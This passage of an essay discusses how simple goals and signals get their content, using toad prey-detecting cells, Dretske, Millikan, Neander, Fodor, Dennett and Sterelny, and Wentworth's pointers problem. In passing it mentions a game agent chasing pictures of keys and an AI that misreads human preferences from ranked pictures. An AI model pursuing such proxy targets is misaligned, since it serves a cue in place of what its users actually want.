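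To separate the effect of the effort and risk of removing an egg from the effect of the bird's expectations about cuckoos, an experiment has to change one and leave the other alone. Ruiz-Raya, Soler and colleagues (2015), in *Could a Factor That Does Not Affect Egg Recognition Influence the Decision*, varied the weight of the eggs they gave to blackbirds. Extra weight makes an egg harder to remove without changing how foreign it looks or how common the bird expects cuckoos to be. Blackbirds ejected heavy eggs less often, even after apparently recognizing them. This suggests that the effort or risk of removing an egg affects the decision, though some birds may have tried and failed. Filming whether a bird tries to lift the egg would help to distinguish these explanations.

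*Patterns of stress response to foreign eggs by a rejecter host* (Abolins‐Abols, Peterson and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier experiments on American robins in which lowering a stress hormone made females less likely to reject foreign eggs and raising it made them more likely to. The hormone might help a robin recognize a foreign egg, or make her readier to remove one she has already recognized. Filming how treated robins touch and inspect their eggs, and whether they eject them, could show which.

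## The toad and the moving strip: what a simple goal is about

Biologists have to judge what a blackbird has registered from how often she touches an egg. In the common toad, the German zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert and his colleagues recorded from the nerve cells that respond to prey just before the toad goes after it. Philosophers have argued about toads and frogs for decades, because it is hard to say what the firing is about even when we know which cells fire and when.

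### Lengthwise and crosswise

Toads eat small animals that move, such as beetles, woodlice, worms and millipedes. A toad that notices one to the side turns towards it, approaches, looks at it with both eyes and snaps. Toads seldom turn towards a moving object that lacks the features of prey, so researchers can measure how attractive a dummy is by counting how many times per minute a toad turns towards it.

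Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo (L.) Visual System*, report such counts for 20 toads. Black shapes moved horizontally against a white background, 7 centimetres from the toad's eyes. The researchers started with a square 2.5 millimetres wide and stretched it in steps to 25 millimetres, either along its direction of movement or across it. Toads preferred strips that moved lengthwise, like a worm, to the same strips moving crosswise. The longer a crosswise strip was, the less they turned towards it. The researchers expressed the preference as

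D = (R_lengthwise − R_crosswise) / (R_lengthwise + R_crosswise)

where R is the average number of turns. A toad that turned 30 times a minute towards one strip and twice towards the other would score 0.88, and one with no preference would score 0.

A horizontal strip attracts toads when it moves sideways but not when it moves up or down, so the cue is the relation between shape and movement, not the shape itself. Young toads show this preference after metamorphosis even if they have never caught prey.

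### Cells that match the behaviour

The toad's retina sends signals to two main areas, the optic tectum in the midbrain and the pretectal thalamus just in front of it. Ewert and colleagues showed similar strips to paralysed toads, recorded from six classes of cell, and compared the effect of the strip's length on the cells' firing with its effect on how toads turn.

| Cell class | Location | Cells recorded | Correlation with turning, lengthwise strips | Correlation with turning, crosswise strips |
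|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | Retina | 10 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| R3 | Retina | 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| R4 | Retina | 10 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| TH3 | Pretectal thalamus | 21 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| T5(1) | Optic tectum | 20 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| T5(2) | Optic tectum | 18 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The T5(2) cells matched the behaviour best, but the table alone is modest evidence for singling them out, since each correlation rests on only five lengths and the R2 cells matched it nearly as well. Later recordings from freely moving toads are more convincing. Ewert, in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, reports that a T5(2) cell's firing rose steeply when a lengthwise strip entered its part of the visual field, and the toad turned just after the peak. When the same strip moved crosswise, the cell fired once or twice and the toad sat still.

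In Ewert's model, T5(2) cells receive excitation from T5(1) cells and inhibition from TH3 cells, which respond to crosswise extent. His group tested the role of this inhibition by destroying the pretectal area on one side while recording from a T5(2) cell. The cell and the toad both stopped distinguishing the two kinds of movement. Toads with such damage treat every moving object as prey and no longer try to escape from large ones. Weak electrical stimulation of the tectum near T5(2) cells makes an intact toad turn or snap when no prey is present.

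### Food or a small thing moving lengthwise

When a healthy toad snaps at cardboard, its T5(2) cells are firing as they would for a worm. If the signal is about food, it is false, and the toad has misidentified its target. If it is about a small elongated thing moving lengthwise, it is true, and the toad has found what it was after, though it can't eat it. More recordings may not settle which reading is right, because supporters of both can agree on everything that makes the cells fire and still disagree about what gives the signal its content, and so about what would make it correct.

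Scientists also describe the toad's T5(2) cells differently. Ewert prefers to call them prey detectors rather than worm detectors, since they also respond to other shapes. Wang and Arbib, who modelled the toad's visual system, write that a T5(2) cell's firing signals a worm-like stimulus. Ewert defines prey by what toads try to catch, so although the word suggests food, the category includes a cardboard strip that toads readily catch.

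A toad snaps at the front end of a black strip on a white background, but at the back end of a white strip on a black background. With the white strip it usually misses, because it snaps behind the strip. Ewert suggests that the toad aims at the edge where the scene turns from light to dark, which is at the front of a black strip and the back of a white one. This makes a darkening edge a third candidate for what the signal is about. If the signal is about that edge, a toad that snaps at the empty space behind a white strip has made no mistake either.

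### Dretske and the magnetic bacteria

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), the philosopher Fred Dretske tied content to reliable indication. A signal carries the information that something is F only if, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, F is certain:

P(F | signal) = 1

This leaves no room for error. If cardboard can set off the toad's cells, their firing never carried the information that food was there, so it can't have carried it falsely. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske therefore says that an internal state is about F if its function is to indicate F. It acquires that function when learning makes it a cause of some movement because it indicates F. This view is attractive because it gives content a role in explaining behaviour. If a butterfly makes a bird sick and the bird then avoids similar butterflies, it does so because of what an internal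 state has come to indicate. The view is less helpful in explaining the toad's preference for lengthwise strips, which is inborn rather than learned.

Dretske had raised the main problem himself in his 1986 essay "Misrepresentation". Some aquatic bacteria contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that align them with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, this guides them down and away from oxygen-rich surface water, which is poisonous to them. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The magnetosomes have then misled the bacteria if their job is to indicate oxygen-poor water, but have worked correctly if their job is to indicate the direction of the local field. Dretske thought that nothing about such a simple organism determines which job they have.

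### What the user needs and what the detector responds to

Ruth Millikan thinks that what a signal is about depends on the mechanisms that use it, often called its consumers. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) holds that a signal describes the condition that must hold for its consumers to do their job in the way that explains why they evolved. For example, a belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet can help keep its owner dry, in the normal way, only if the umbrella is there. Similarly, magnetosomes help bacteria only if they lead away from oxygen. DeLancey's *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* explains that, on her theory, they therefore represent the direction away from oxygen, not magnetic north. In the toad, the consumers are the systems that turn, snap and swallow. They feed the toad only if food is there, so the signal is about food, and it is false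 when cardboard triggers it.

The best argument for this view is that it allows for error, even frequent error. Millikan points out that the eyeblink reflex may fire uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye, yet its function is still to protect the eye. A toad's signal could likewise be about food even where most small moving things were inedible.

The main objection is that the users need many conditions to hold, and it seems odd to build them all into the content of a few cells' firing. A meal helps a toad only if it is also digestible and free of poison, and if nothing eats the toad while it swallows. Paul Pietroski pressed a related point in 1992 with an imaginary species, the kimu. A mutation makes some kimus see red and like it, so they climb a hill each dawn to look at the sky, which happens to keep them away from predators called snorfs. On a theory like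 Millikan's, the state that red produces in them seems to be about the absence of snorfs, even though no kimu could recognise a snorf. Defenders can accept this result, but then the content has little to do with what the animal can tell apart.

Karen Neander looked instead at how the signal arises. In her 1995 article "Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning", and at greater length in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), she argued that a sensory system evolved to produce each signal in response to something, and that the signal is about that thing. The system can respond only to what causes the signal. A beetle's size, shape and movement cause the toad's cells to fire, but its nutritional value does not, so the signal is about something small and elongated that moves lengthwise.

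Neander's view fits the way neuroscientists explain recognition, by finding out which shapes drive which cells. It also clearly explains what goes wrong in toads with pretectal damage. Their cells fire at large squares and crosswise strips, but the system did not evolve to respond to those shapes this way, so the signals are false. On Millikan's theory, the signals are also false whenever those objects aren't food. The two theories differ only on the healthy toad and the cardboard strip. Neander accepted that this toad perceives the strip correctly.

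The cells respond to a strip only through light on the retina, so one could object that their content might as well be a pattern of light, such as the darkening edge. Neander answered that the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and that the content is the object. One could also say that the toad responds to the object as a means of getting food, but Neander didn't go that far, because being food plays no part in making the cells fire. Her reason is principled, but it relies on the causal requirement that Millikan rejects.

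### Features that always occurred together

In *A Theory of Content* (1990), Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't supply what either theory needs. He wrote about frogs and flies, but the argument also applies to toads. Suppose that every small elongated thing that moved lengthwise near the toad's ancestors was food. A toad that went for food and a toad that went for anything with that shape and motion would then have snapped at the same objects and left the same number of offspring, so selection couldn't have favored one over the other. The mug robot's training has the same problem, with reward in place of offspring.

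A standard reply uses a distinction that the philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated with a toy. Balls of several sizes fall through a series of sieves, and only the smallest, which all happen to be green, reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, because their size lets them through, not their colour. Two features can therefore always occur together even though only one of them causes the outcome.

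This answers Fodor in cases where one feature plays no causal role, but in the toad's case both do. The beetle's shape and movement made the ancestors' cells fire, and its nutrients kept the ancestors alive. Without either, the mechanism would not have spread. So "selected for" applies to both features, at different points in the same causal chain, and this is roughly where Neander and Millikan disagree. The history may be definite and still not settle which point fixes the content.

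The features did not always occur together. In *Configurational pattern discrimination in toads*, Wang and Ewert mention leaves moving in the wind and objects floating on water as things that can look like prey. An ancestor that could tell these from food at a glance would have wasted fewer snaps, so selection could have favoured it. Apparently no such toad arose, or its advantage was too small to matter. Selection did have variation to act on when it came to telling food from things that move crosswise, and toads do make this distinction.

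Fodor proposed a theory that doesn't rely on history. On this theory, horses sometimes make people think "cow" only because cows do, but cows would have that effect even if horses didn't, so the thought is about cows. Beetles seem to set off the toad's cells only because small moving things do, which would make the signal about small moving things. Critics usually object that the theory doesn't explain why one connection depends on the other.

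Finer distinctions are even harder to draw. In an online discussion among philosophers, *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, one commenter argues that neither indication nor function can make a thought be about cows rather than undetached cow parts, which are present whenever a cow is. We can predict a toad's behavior without settling this, but it suggests that even a very good theory of this type will not always determine which of two such things a thought is about.

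### Signals that describe and direct

So far, this report has treated the toad's signal as a perception that might be true or false. Millikan thinks that in simple animals such a signal is also a goal. She starts with the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list, which could be a shopping list or an inventory of what someone has bought. When the list doesn't match what's in the bag, the mistake is in the bag if it's a shopping list and in the list if it's an inventory. Desires are like shopping lists in this way, and beliefs are like inventories.

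Millikan argues that more primitive representations both describe the world and direct action. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a hen finds food, her call brings the chicks to it. The call describes what is the case, that there is food here now, and directs the chicks to come and eat. Millikan assumes that the call leads straight to movement, without the chick first forming a belief about food, consulting a desire to eat, and working out what to do.

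On her account, separate beliefs and desires come later and demand more of an animal. Facts and goals are useless to it without each other, so it benefits from having them separately only if it can combine them by some kind of inference.

The T5(2) cells fit this description well. They sort moving objects by shape and send fibres to the part of the brainstem that controls the jaw and tongue. Ewert compares the mechanism to the head of Janus, with one face towards the senses and one towards movement. If the toad has only this one state, we can't ask whether its perception of the cardboard or its goal is wrong. The damage to the pretectal area was a single injury, but it changed both which objects the cells responded to as prey and which objects the toad pursued. It would be arbitrary to call one of these changes the real one.

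Other findings suggest that recognizing prey and being ready to hunt it have begun to separate in toads. Toads are occasionally inattentive and ignore a strip moving lengthwise. Their T5(2) cells then fire only weakly, but still more for a lengthwise strip than for a crosswise one, so some of the sorting continues even when the toad doesn't hunt. Stimulating the striatum, part of the forebrain, makes an inattentive toad respond to prey, but it doesn't produce prey-catching when no prey is there. The readiness to hunt therefore depends partly on something other than the recognition of prey.

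The signal also has more than one use. *Eliminate the Middletoad!* (Dennett, 1987) describes how, in Ewert's model, cells of this type combine with others to select a movement. If they fire together with cells that detect movement anywhere in view, the toad turns. If they fire with cells that indicate closeness, it fixes the object with its eyes. A signal that contributes to several different actions is a little more like a description than the hen's call is. But all of these actions are steps in catching prey. As far as these experiments show, the toad doesn't use the same signal to remember where the beetles are for when it is hungry.

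In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that if simple representations have this double content, then theories like Millikan's imply that all representations have it, which removes much of the reason for introducing the category. This might follow because Millikan's theory defines what a signal describes by what its users do with it, and every signal has some use. The objection is serious for her definition but matters less for the toad, because the evidence that its perception and goal are hard to separate comes from its wiring.

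### The coin-slot machine

Daniel Dennett doubted that there is any hidden fact for these theories to find. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) discusses an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain physical state, Q. Some metal slugs also put it into Q, and we call those cases mistakes.

The owner then ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, thickness, diameter and composition as an American quarter and differs only in its design. Panamanian coins put the machine into Q, and this now counts as correct, while accepting an American quarter counts as an error, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett concludes that only the intentions of the people who design, own and use the machine make it a detector of quarters rather than of quarters-or-slugs.

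A toad has no owner, and Dennett puts natural selection in the designer's place. But natural selection has no intentions for biologists to discover. When two accounts of a mechanism's function are equally well supported, he thinks there is no fact about which is right, and so no fact about what the mechanism's signals mean. He considers "recognized as prey" a sensible reading of the T5(2) cells' firing because of what that firing normally contributes to the toad's life. In his view, the reliable correlations that Dretske and Fodor emphasised can only limit the possible readings.

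We can construct a version of the Panama case with a toad. Suppose a keeper gives a toad a worm every time it snaps at a cardboard strip. Each snap is still an error by the standard of the toad's ancestors, but in its present life cardboard is an excellent sign of food, and by that standard the toad is right to go for it. On the first day, before it has learned anything, its brain is the same as any other toad's.

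The obvious objection is that the machine gets its content from its users' intentions, which must get their own content from somewhere. Dennett replies that people are in the same position as the machine. He argues that evolution built us as it built the toad, and that no deeper facts fix what our thoughts mean. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, since it seems that a person can know what she means however others interpret her.

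We can at least conclude that whether something counts as a mistake can depend on a standard outside the system, while what the system does next depends on its mechanism. Someone who knows exactly which coins the machine accepts can predict its behavior equally well in both countries. The same is true of the game agent that chased the pictures of keys in its inventory.

### One cue or many

Dennett also writes that toads will go on striking at dummies indefinitely. He suggests that we would see more in them if they were harder to fool and could learn that someone was manipulating them and take countermeasures.

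He overstates how easy toads are to fool. Ewert reports that when researchers show a toad the same worm-like object repeatedly, it eventually stops responding. Wang and Ewert suggest that this may keep toads from repeatedly chasing things like windblown leaves. But the toad may not have learned that the object is inedible. Repetition alone might be enough to stop the response, and a differently marked strip of the same size can immediately restore it in full. Researchers could test this by showing two groups of toads the same strip equally often and feeding only one group for snapping at it. If the response faded equally fast in both groups, the toads would be losing interest in the pattern rather than learning about food.

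In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), Kim Sterelny used this sort of difference to distinguish two kinds of system. A detection system responds to its target through a single cue, while a robust tracking system uses many. Ants, for example, detect their dead by a single cue. In 1958, E. O. Wilson and colleagues put oleic acid, a substance that forms in dead ants, on live ones, and their nestmates carried them, still kicking, to the refuse pile. Sterelny argued that relying on a single cue serves an animal badly when other animals gain from hiding or faking it, and that this favours tracking by several cues.

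The distinction matters for content because of a point Dretske made in the same essay as the bacteria example. If an animal relies on one cue, that cue explains its behaviour as well as the target does, and more simply. If it finds food by sight, smell, taste and memory, the cues have little in common except food. If it can also learn new cues, no fixed list of them can explain its behaviour, because the list keeps changing while the target stays the same. The shortest accurate description is then that the animal is after food.

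This is a matter of degree. Gulls go further than the ants, since they respond to the size, colour and speckling of dummy eggs. Toads can also learn to some extent. When keepers feed them by hand, they come to associate the hand with food. But the training also weakens their preference for lengthwise strips, and Ewert suggests that it makes them readier to pursue non-prey and even predator-like objects. If researchers then inactivate a part of the forebrain involved in learning, the inborn preference returns. The toad seems to have relaxed its standard for what to catch more than it has learned a new way of recognising food.

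Sterelny distinguished how many cues an animal uses from whether its representation is tied to one particular response. An animal could identify a predator by ten cues and do nothing with the information except flee. Its signal would then be about predators in a fairly definite sense, but its perception and its goal could still be a single state of the kind Millikan describes. We can tell perception and goal apart only in a system that can put the same information to different uses.

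### Goals defined over hidden variables

John Wentworth, in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), describes goals at the far end of this scale. He considers an idealised agent with a model of the world. Most of the model's variables are hidden, which means that the agent infers them and never observes them directly. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are all hidden in this sense, since the eyes receive only light. The agent chooses the action a that maximises

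E[u(H) | o, a]

Here o is what the agent has observed, H is the hidden variables, and u is how much the agent values each state of H. The observations affect the agent's estimate of H, but u doesn't depend on them. Such an agent wants other people to be happy, and smiling faces matter to it only as evidence of happiness.

For an agent like this, perception and goal are separate parts of the calculation, so it can be wrong about H while u stays the same, or have a strange u and still estimate H accurately. A system that responds to one cue doesn't need this division. We could describe it as inferring a hidden variable called "food" from lengthwise movement alone, but the extra variable wouldn't help explain what the system does.

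The difference should show when someone takes the usual cue away. Suppose the mug robot works in grey light, where it can't tell blue from any other colour, and finds an object that has an even chance of being a mug. Fetching a mug is worth 10 points, fetching anything else costs 10, and leaving the object is worth 0. If the robot fetches it at once, it can expect

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0

If it first feels for a handle, and this settles the matter, it will fetch the object only when it is a mug, which is worth

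0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

A robot whose goal is mugs should therefore feel for the handle as long as the effort loses it fewer than 5 points. A robot that only responds to blue would stop or wander. A third robot, with a model of the world and the goal of blue things, would carry the object to a window to see its color. So the test is to remove the usual cue and see whether the system looks for other evidence of the target and, just as informatively, what kind of evidence it looks for.

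Frogs do badly on a version of this test. Jerome Lettvin and colleagues, who studied the frog's retina in the 1950s, wrote that a frog will starve when surrounded by food that doesn't move. A frog that represented food as distinct from movement would have good reason to nudge a motionless fly.

### What the test leaves open

The frog may fail because it has no other way to identify food at a distance, or because looking for more evidence takes more effort than it is usually worth. The failure would then reflect limited ability, and the frog's goal could still be food. A fair test has to offer evidence that the system can detect and has used before.

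Success is also ambiguous, because a robot that feels for handles may have learned two cues, blue and handles, and fall back on the second when the first is missing. Testing more cues doesn't settle this, since the robot may just have learned a longer list. A better test would use evidence that the robot learned about for some other purpose. Suppose it learns, while sorting crockery by sound, that mugs ring when tapped, and later taps objects in the dark when someone asks for a mug. That behavior is easier to explain with a model that connects sounds to mugs and a goal that concerns mugs than with a list of rewarded cues.

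Even this wouldn't settle every question about content. Dennett imagines a tribe that uses the word "glug" for the explosive gas in its marshes, which is always methane. When a visitor shows them acetylene, they call it glug too. This is a mistake if they meant methane, but not if they meant any gas of that general type. They might test for glug by smell, flame and sound and get the same results for both gases. Having many cues rules out the cues themselves as the content, but it can't distinguish two targets that share all of them. Dennett thinks that, until the visitor teaches them chemistry, there may be no answer to which they meant.

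Wentworth's agent raises a different problem. It acts on its estimate of the hidden variables, so an observer who sees only its actions can't fully recover what it values. He gives the example of someone who cares about the happiness of people they will never be able to influence. None of that person's choices will reveal the concern. He also describes an AI that tries to learn human preferences by asking people to rank pictures of possible worlds. People rank a world low when the pictures show mass graves, and the AI may conclude that they mind only atrocities that appear in the news.

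The hidden variable may also correspond to nothing real. Someone can care about the happiness of ghosts, look for evidence of it in many ways, and adjust her behaviour sensibly to what she finds. She would pass the test, and her goal would clearly be about more than cues such as creaking floorboards. But there are no ghosts, so nobody could say which state of the world would satisfy that goal.
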